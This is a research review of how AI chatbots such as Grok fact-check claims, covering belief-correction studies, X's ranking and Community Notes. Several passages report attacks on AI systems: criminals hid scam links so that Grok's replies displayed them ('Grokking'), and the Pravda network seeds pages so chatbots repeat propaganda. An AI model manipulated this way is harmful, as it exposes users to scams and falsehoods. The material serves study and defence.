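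Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's check, those who opened it were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly labelled false than those who didn't. This gap may not be a backfire effect, because people may have opened the checks for headlines they already found believable. Any study that compares people who send verification requests with people who don't will have the same problem.

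### Newer chatbots with web search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbot had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones.

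| Headline | Verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |

An "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's hedged answers in 2023 had raised belief in them. The explicit label may explain the difference, because readers learn from it that the chatbot looked for support and didn't find enough. The label can also make people doubt true stories, as it did in the first study.

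The chatbot could make many mistakes and still lower average trust in false headlines. If it only answered "True" or "False", it would need to be right more than 37% of the time, using the first study's figures, or 24% using the second's.

Newly planted fakes would be a harder test. He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, so every one had already been debunked. They also told the chatbot to cite a fact-check where possible and limited its searches to a list of news outlets. A new fake has no fact-check to cite, and the open web includes pages from the campaign that planted it.

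A chatbot's friendly manner may make its errors worse. In experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

He and colleagues made one version of their chatbot lean left and another lean right. The lean made no difference to how much a correct verdict reduced trust in false headlines. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was biased.

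### Private conversations about conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a private answer can correct a belief comes from experiments in which participants brought the claim themselves. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

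In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants, and that some published figures were hard to reproduce from the public data. In Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released that September, the main sample falls from 2,190 to 2,044 people, but the estimate remains about 20%. The same team has since repeated the result with new participants, which supports it better than a reanalysis does.

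*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Presenting the exchange as a debate, halving the length of the AI's replies, and warning people that it would try to change their minds each made no detectable difference. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other features may have had smaller effects.

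A second experiment, using GPT-5.2, tested whether lowering people's belief required a conversation. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. An AI checker that sends one well-argued reply could therefore achieve most of the effect of a full conversation.

*Just the Facts* also counted how many people stopped believing, which the studies of corrections in the previous section did not. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after a conversation and 16.8% after a single message, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Subtracting the control rate suggests that a private answer changes the minds of roughly 15% to 22% of believers, at least at first. If 30% of the people who saw a fake believed it, b1 in the break-even formula would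 be about 0.05 or 0.06. That would be too low to justify many public debunks, but a private answer is a gain whenever b1 is positive.

Most of these theories were old, and the model could draw on years of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points more than a chat on an unrelated subject, roughly half the effect of the full conversation with GPT-5.2. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point.

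Very little was known about Trump's attacker at the time. In conversations about the shooting, the model relied less on evidence than with older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources. These methods might also work for a planted fake, although the model at least had news coverage of the shooting to draw on.

A verdict seems to persuade people less when it comes without reasons. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than simply telling them it was wrong.

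Trust in AI helps a little but doesn't explain the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. Costello, Pennycook and Rand contributed to most of this research, so a result from a separate team is useful. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots lowered belief in health conspiracies even though people's awareness that they were talking to an AI made the chatbots less effective.

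Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against it. The paper reports that the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Nobody would tell a fact-checking tool to argue for a false claim, but a tool that relied on pages from a campaign promoting one could do so by mistake.

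### Who chose the claim and who saw the answer

The experiments differ in ways that affect how well they apply to a real verification request:

| Experiment | Who chose the claim | Had participants met it? | Who saw the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aslett and colleagues | Researchers | They read the article first; some may have seen it earlier | Only the searcher |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Researchers | The check appeared together with the headline | Each participant saw the same text |
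| He and colleagues | Researchers | They rated the headline before chatting | Only the participant |
| *Just the Facts* and the 2024 study | Participants | Yes, and they believed it | Only the participant |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Participants, about an event the researchers chose | Yes, and they held conspiratorial views about it | Only the participant |

A person who sincerely asks about a planted fake has chosen the claim and already seen it, like participants in the conspiracy studies, but may still be undecided. The closest match is the study that randomly assigned participants to arguments for or against a theory, because they had chosen the theory and were unsure about it. Its result suggests that such people's beliefs can shift a lot in either direction, so the accuracy of the answer matters a great deal.

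The private conversations show that a chatbot can correct one person's belief without showing the claim to anyone else. The researchers didn't track whether participants repeated the claim to friends, so it may still have spread. Privacy also depends on whoever runs the service. The 2024 paper links to a website containing its participants' conversations, which is normal in research but would be a problem for an AI checking service that promised private answers.

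### Answering a sincere question about a planted fake

For someone who has just watched the mosquito-salon video, a private answer is probably better than silence or advice to search the web. Someone who gets no answer is left to look it up alone, perhaps by copying the caption and finding the campaign's own posts. A private reply also gives the campaign no new audience if the person asking is one of its operators.

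The reply should explain why the video is fake. The evidence in Ukrinform's debunk would fit in one message. Part of that evidence is that the video doesn't appear on Euronews' own channels, which a checker could find even before anyone had published a debunk.

A checker that can't settle a claim should say so plainly and describe where it looked. An answer like "I found this only on the channels that first posted it, and the outlet named in the video has not published it" gives the person a reason for doubt. By contrast, ChatGPT's unsure answers in 2023, whose wording was close to "This is possible, but I have no information about it", left more people believing false headlines.

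## Studies of corrections and AI replies on live platforms

When someone tags Grok under a post on X, their question is a public reply to the post. If replies help a post spread, people who doubt a planted fake could help it spread by asking about it.

### What people ask

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers every English-language fact-checking request that X users made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own bot on the platform. The 1,671,841 requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

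Demand has probably grown since then. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 8,100 such requests a day. Renault and colleagues' total works out at roughly 7,000 a day, even though it covers both bots and every phrasing.

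The number of requests to Grok overstates how many people want an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests by their wording, and it labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Users sometimes tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok fell 9.5 percentage points short of the human level. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the public bot and did not differ significantly from the humans.

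Wack and Warren cite a revised version of the paper, which counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The rate among fact-checkers fell by almost five points between the two versions, so these samples are too small to show exactly how far the bots trail professionals. Both versions describe the bots of 2025.

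The two bots often disagreed. On posts that both rated, they gave the same evaluation 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Posts that attract requests to both bots may be unusually contentious, so they could disagree less on ordinary posts.

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested whether these answers change beliefs. Seeing the AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but Perplexity's checks produced no such split. X always shows the bot's name, so the results with the name shown better indicate how users there would respond. However, participants had to read the check, whereas X users can scroll past it.

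Users who asked Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

About half of the posts that people question may be accurate. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. In a sample, a second AI model's verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. A public reply that confirms a true post does no harm by exposing more people to it, so refusing all public requests to guard against planted fakes would withhold many harmless answers.

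That figure is less informative about planted fakes. Wack and Warren collected the posts in August 2026, at least five months after the requests, and by then 11.5% of the posts had been deleted, removed or made private. X takes down many of Operation Overload's posts, so fakes are probably overrepresented among the missing posts.

### How many people see the answers

Grok's replies usually have a tiny audience. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 posts invoking Grok, along with its replies, from the bot's first three months on X, March to May 2025. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues conclude that the person who asked is usually the main reader.

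Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of the prompts to Grok as requests for verification, compared with 7.6% in Renault and colleagues' study. The two studies used different definitions, and Bobek and colleagues included every language. Their data also come from a period when many people were trying Grok for the first time, and over three-quarters of the users in their sample invoked it only once.

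A median of 44 is a poor guide to total exposure, because a few widely seen replies could account for most of it. If one reply in a thousand got 100,000 impressions, those replies alone would add 100 to the mean number of impressions per reply.

Even replies that few people see could matter for an obscure fake. If fifty accounts asked Grok about the graffiti post that had 720 views after eight days, and each answer got 44 impressions, the answers would get 2,200 impressions in total. Most would probably come from people already reading the thread, but if a third came from new people, the requests would roughly double the fake's audience. The same requests would add almost nothing to the audience of a video with two million views.

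People also tend to ask late. The median verification request came about six hours after the post, and Grok then took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer. By early 2026 Wack and Warren measured a shorter delay of 59 seconds, but many readers will already have seen the post before anyone asks Grok about it.

A fact-checking request can also draw attention to a post from outside its thread. In March 2026 Indicator launched a public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language fact-checking requests to Grok. For each post, it shows the number of requests, a typical reply and any Community Notes. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against relying on Grok during breaking news, but argues that many "is this true" replies are a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

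This makes the tracker useful to journalists, and a campaign might want its fakes listed there for the same reason. The researchers in Riga showed that comments are cheap to buy, and a bought comment can tag Grok. Mantzarlis doesn't report that anyone has bought comments to get a post onto the tracker. Ranking posts by the number of established accounts that ask Grok about them, instead of by the number of requests, would make this more expensive.

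Some users may prefer to have Grok correct someone, rather than do it themselves, because it is safer. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that invoked Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the corrections people wrote themselves and none of those that invoked Grok.

The difference is striking, but Caramancion counted replies that only asked Grok a question as corrections, and a question gives an angry reader less to attack. He also included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and the median Grok answer receives none. If the finding holds more widely, Grok will encourage people to challenge posts when they would otherwise have stayed silent, which will add to the replies under false posts.

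### How replies enter X's ranking

X published its most recent ranking code in August 2026. As JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, a model predicts about sixty things that a particular viewer might do with a post, such as like it, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table uses four of the weights that Social Media Today lists, with illustrative probabilities for one viewer:

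| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.033 |

If the predicted chance of this viewer replying doubled, the total would rise to 0.083, two and a half times as much. The published weights include no separate entry for replies that doubt the post, so a post that makes people want to ask "is this true?" could rank well for that reason alone.

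The formula applies its weights to the model's predictions of what a given viewer will do and doesn't count the replies a post already has, so fifty accounts asking Grok about a fake don't add 250 points to its score. They could still have an indirect effect if the model learns from their behaviour that similar users tend to reply to such posts. According to X's description, the system retrieves engagement counts for each post, but this doesn't show whether a high count improves the post's ranking.

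Asking also affects what the requester sees next, because recent activity helps determine which posts the system retrieves. In a study of 715 American users, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that X's "For You" feed favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains that the system treats engagement, especially replies, as a sign of interest, even when people reply in anger. The study compared this feed with posts from accounts users had chosen to follow. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so some of the difference would probably exist even if replies had no weight.

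Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed part of this explanation. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". In July 2026, after the study, X began giving more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, a change Bier called a "15x boost". In the code that JOPR describes, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which quadruples it. The bonus applies only to original posts by people who follow each other, so it should favor friends' posts over a bot's fake.

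The followers of the person who asks Grok about the fake are perhaps its most likely new audience. X can show them the question in their feeds, although it multiplies the score of any reply by 0.75. It also drops a reply if the post above it fails to load, so followers who see the question will normally see the fake too. Grok's answer is a separate post, and X keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation, so a follower could see the fake and the question without the answer.

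Asking Grok about a fake in a new thread may spread the fake further than asking in a reply to an existing post. Bobek and colleagues found that 20.2% of prompts to Grok started a new thread. A new post that quotes a fake reaches the requester's followers as an original post and avoids the 0.75 multiplier.

A higher score doesn't necessarily bring a proportionally larger audience, though. After X first released its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that scores affect reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. Only the company could know how large the effect is, and only if it had tested for it.

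### Measuring what a request does to reach

No published study appears to measure how invoking Grok on a post changes that post's reach. Bobek and colleagues measured the audience for Grok's answers. The audits described in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compare whole feeds, such as an algorithmic timeline and a chronological one, and don't isolate the effect of one kind of reply.

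Comparing posts that drew requests with posts that didn't would give the wrong answer, because popular posts have more viewers who might ask. Tracking views before and after a request would have a similar problem, since people may start asking just as a post starts to spread for some other reason.

X could answer the question with an experiment. It would randomly assign posts to three groups the first time someone tagged Grok under them:

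- In one group, the request and the answer would both be public, as they are now.
- In another, the request would be public but Grok would answer privately.
- In the last, both the request and the answer would be private.

Comparing the last two groups would show how the public request affects a post's reach, and comparing the first two would show what the public answer adds. X would have to apply the same rule to every request about a post. It would count the real people who saw each post over the next few days, and how many of them also saw Grok's answer. It should report the results for obscure posts separately, because an average over all posts could hide a large effect on them.

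The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If the natural logarithm of a post's later views has a standard deviation of 1 after adjusting for its views before the request, researchers would need about 1,700 posts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in views. At the rate of requests that Wack and Warren's sample implies, X could enrol enough posts in a day or two.

Outside researchers could run a smaller version with volunteers who install a browser extension. When a volunteer is about to tag Grok, the extension would either let the request through or give a private answer instead. The researchers would have to use X's public view counter, which includes bots. The volunteers' followers may also differ from those of typical users.

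Neither experiment would show what a coordinated campaign can do with many requests. To test that, researchers could publish harmless, true posts from their own accounts and randomly assign each one to receive zero, one or twenty requests. They should also give some posts twenty ordinary comments, to find out whether tagging Grok has any effect that other replies don't.

### What Community Notes do to a post's spread

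The evidence about Community Notes is much better. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) cites a test on Twitter during the programme's pilot phase, in which Wojcik and colleagues reported in 2022 that displaying a note could reduce reposts by up to 34%. That figure is the most favourable result, and the programme has changed considerably since.

Later studies had conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one estimate that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and another analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A third study, from 2023, found that engagement rose after a note appeared. The note may not have caused the increase, because posts that attract notes are often still gaining attention.

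More recently, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) compared the growth in reposts after a note with the growth expected without one, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Notes reduced this growth by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones, an average of 393 and 198 fewer reposts respectively. Notes that appeared early worked better. The study also found signs that a note can draw attention to a stale post, which is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a correction spreads a claim on a live platform.

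These percentages cover only the reposts that come after the note. If a post has already collected 80% of the reposts it would ever get, halving the rest reduces the total by 10%. A note that works well can therefore have little effect on total reposts if it arrives late, which may explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies.

Notes are slow to appear. Among posts on which users had invoked Grok, Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. In Wack and Warren's newer data, the median was 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, and 82.7% of the notes appeared within a day. These figures exclude posts that never received a public note, so they understate the delay for a typical false post.

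Most posts that people question don't get a public note. Wack and Warren found one on only 968 of 29,294 posts, or 3.3%. Even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% had one. They counted only notes that were visible when they collected the data, so they may have missed some that had appeared earlier and then lost their "helpful" rating.

When a note appears in time, it can reduce exposure as well as belief, because fewer reposts should mean fewer new viewers. A note is probably the safest way for an editor or AI checker to correct a fake publicly without spreading it further.

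These estimates may not apply to fakes that depend on bots, because a bot won't read a note and decide not to repost. The estimates also come from posts whose notes had support across political camps. Such posts may be more clearly false than the rest, and people might keep sharing a more ambiguous post even with a note under it.

AI replies may have contributed to the drop in note submissions after Grok's launch. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project Community Notes activity without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This comparison is better evidence than the timing alone, but three months is a short baseline.

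Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more or less likely to receive a note request or a helpful note. This doesn't rule out Zhou and Hou's explanation, because contributors may be writing fewer notes on all posts, including those where nobody tagged Grok. If so, replies that a few dozen people see are replacing corrections that appear prominently under a post.

### What corrections do to the person corrected

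A correction might also make the person corrected more careful about what they share later. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tested this in a 2021 field experiment on Twitter by directly correcting users who had shared false political news. According to the summary in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), the corrected users then reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic content, but their original posts didn't change.

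One explanation is that a public correction makes people think more about defending themselves or their side and less about accuracy. Everyone in the experiment had already shared false political news, so people who share a health rumour or a mosquito-salon video might react differently. The experiment also took place before Grok existed, and a correction from another user may feel more personal than one from a bot.

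Chuai and colleagues studied Community Notes on a much larger scale. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction, using posts published between October 2022 and June 2024. They compared these with similar posts on which someone had proposed a note that X never displayed, and estimated the effect from the difference between the two groups' changes in behaviour.

After a first correction, the number of original posts barely changed (−0.1%, 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). For posts that a language model judged misleading, the estimate was a 3.8% increase over four days (interval −0.7% to 8.4%). The study found no sign that authors learn from being corrected, and a substantial short-term fall in misleading posts looks unlikely.

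The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content before the correction published 10.2% more original posts in the four weeks after it. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that were misleading didn't change detectably, so they seem to have posted more of everything.

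This study wasn't an experiment, so something else may have changed for these accounts when the notes appeared. An author whose post is attracting a lot of attention might both receive a note and decide to post more. The comparison with posts whose notes never appeared should reduce this problem, but those posts may have attracted a different kind of attention.

The sample also excludes accounts that X had suspended, or that their owners had deleted or made private, by the time the data was collected. This would leave out many of the accounts behind planted fakes. The people running those accounts already know the material is false, so a correction is unlikely to make them more careful.

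The 2021 and 2026 results can both be right, because Mosleh and colleagues saw the deterioration only in reposts and Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts. Neither study found an overall change in original posts. A Community Note may therefore still make people repost worse material.

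## Tests and failures of AI checkers given planted material

An AI checker can spread a planted fake by confirming it, by repeating or linking to it while answering, or by citing pages that a campaign published for chatbots to find. Greater accuracy mainly reduces wrong confirmations, and a correct answer can still include a harmful link.

### Confirming a fake

In the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as real footage from Tel Aviv, and challenged others to check it with Grok. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counted 353 requests to Grok about the video and 312 replies. Grok contradicted the uploader when he tagged it himself, but 31% of its replies before a Community Note appeared described the video as showing damage at Tel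 Aviv's airport.

The answers sometimes changed within a minute. Some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that wasn't in the picture. DW had seen a similar failure a month earlier, when Grok linked one AI-generated picture of a burning hangar to real incidents in England, the United States and Vietnam.

Real events can make a fake look better supported. Some of Grok's replies attributed the airport damage to a real missile attack that May. When it checked a fake video of collapsing buildings, Grok relied on accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. During a war, a checker that looks for matching events will usually find some, whether or not the video is real.

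When a checker's answers vary, its error rate per answer understates the risk, because a campaign can keep asking and needs only one confirmation to screenshot. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the fake, five requests would produce at least one confirmation 84% of the time. At a 5% chance, fifty requests would do so 92% of the time. Real replies are probably not independent, since the bot may find the same pages each time, so the true figures would be lower, but still above the error rate per answer.

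Grok became more accurate once the Community Note appeared. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the footage real. DFRLab collected nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict but examined only some viral cases closely, so it gives no overall error rate. In one of those cases, a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok said in each of more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim.

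ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* gives a more favourable account of Grok during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, in three replies on 27 February, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560 replies in 17 languages.

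Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts falsely debunked footage of the school by claiming it came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. A checker too suspicious of war footage could have spread that claim, but Grok repeated the findings of Factnameh, which had traced the key footage to the school.

ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, which leaves out most of the times Grok found no fact-check and guessed. The count therefore can't show how often Grok was right, but it does show that a fact-check can reach people through a chatbot within hours.

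Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has better evidence of what chatbots answer before a debunk exists. In February 2026 its reporters began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing and again afterwards. In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors. For instance, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

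The 39 errors are entries in a list, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry can cover as many as four models, and Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the list. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern a picture or a video. In some of these errors, models called genuine material fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

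OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and given the model links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. X didn't respond.

OpenAI's point about links probably explains some of the stranger answers. ChatGPT identified a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, which suggests that it hadn't seen the picture. But ordinary users paste links too, and a checker that can't open one should tell them so. Google's retest is weak evidence about the original answers because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the website could draw on published debunks. Google may still be right that its consumer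 product would have done better on the first attempt.

Models often did better after a fact check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly once Full Fact's article was online. Two Gemini models, however, still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok dropped a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

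These corrections support the earlier argument for debunking even obscure fakes, because the break-even formula leaves out people who receive a debunk through a chatbot.

### Repeating or linking to a fake while answering

X doesn't allow links in the text of promoted posts, to keep advertisers from sending users to harmful sites. In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, described how criminals had used Grok to get around this rule, a technique researchers called "Grokking". The criminals put a harmful address in a part of the post that X's systems didn't scan, then asked Grok about the post's video. Grok's public reply displayed the address as a clickable link. Paid promotion gave the posts hundreds of thousands of impressions, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025).

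The links led to scams and data-stealing software, according to *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. ThaiCERT also reported that fixes were under way, citing the technology site BleepingComputer. X appears to have made no public statement about the flaw, so it is unclear what the company changed or when.

Grok's answer in these cases could be accurate, since somebody had asked where the video came from and Grok gave the address attached to it. The harm came from showing the link to other people, from an account they had more reason to trust than the advertiser's. In a private chat, only the person asking would have received it. A campaign could advertise a cloned news site the same way, by asking a public checker for the source of a story.

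A chatbot can also repeat so much of a fake that its warning comes too late. In July 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots on false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), one question asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and set out what had supposedly "been reported". Le Point had published no such story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

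Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Someone who read only the opening lines, or saw a screenshot of them, would have seen the fake with a real magazine's name attached. NPR didn't count such answers as debunks.

An AI checker can be right about the claim it was asked to check and still introduce another falsehood. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly found no reports of this. It then added a false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles.

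### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year but has very few readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suspects that the articles are meant for AI models, a practice it calls "LLM grooming".

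NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that the strategy was working. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on fifteen false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in the rest. Fifty-six answers, about 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

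A month later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures. They put thirteen questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question eight times per chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when they encounter data voids.

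The tests asked different questions and counted failures differently:

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims, each asked neutrally, as if true, and with intent to produce misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Five claims from NewsGuard, three widely debunked claims and five with very specific details | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
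| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims, each asked neutrally and as if true | Anything short of a clear debunk | About a quarter of 180 answers |

A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's 2025 audit were written as if by a "malign actor", who sometimes tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Nobody who sincerely wants to check a claim writes such prompts. The audit doesn't break down its results by prompt style, but the mix of prompts could affect the overall rate considerably. For example, if chatbots repeated the falsehood in a hypothetical 60% of answers to the malign actor and 20% of the others, the overall rate would be 33%.

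Small changes in wording may matter too. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and no chatbot cited Pravda. The month between the tests may also have helped, because NewsGuard had by then published a debunk that could have partly filled the data void.

All 34 citations behind the 8% average came from five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. For three questions, including one about whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, Copilot cited Pravda every time. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, and no chatbot cited it when asked about the three widely debunked claims. This concentration matters to a campaign that can choose its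 topic, even though citations were rare overall.

Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, four endorsed the claim. The other thirty didn't, but readers could still follow their links. Ten of those thirty said reports conflicted, ten called the claim unverified, and nine connected it with disinformation. Only one identified Pravda itself as an unreliable source.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for many kinds of question. This is a good argument against the network having broadly changed what chatbots say, but a weaker one against deliberate seeding, because a campaign that invents a story also creates the data void around it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such voids, but doubt that Pravda does, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. Lawfare argues that both explanations apply, with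 some falsehoods drifting into search results and others planted to corrupt AI systems.

The two sides also tend to treat training and searching as one problem. Strictly, grooming means changing what a model learns in training. A link to a recent article shows only that the chatbot found the page in a search. Neither test measured whether Pravda's articles had affected training.

Planted pages can also reach a checker through more trustworthy sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes. Grok relied on a Community Note in the airport case, so a bad link in a note could easily end up in its replies.

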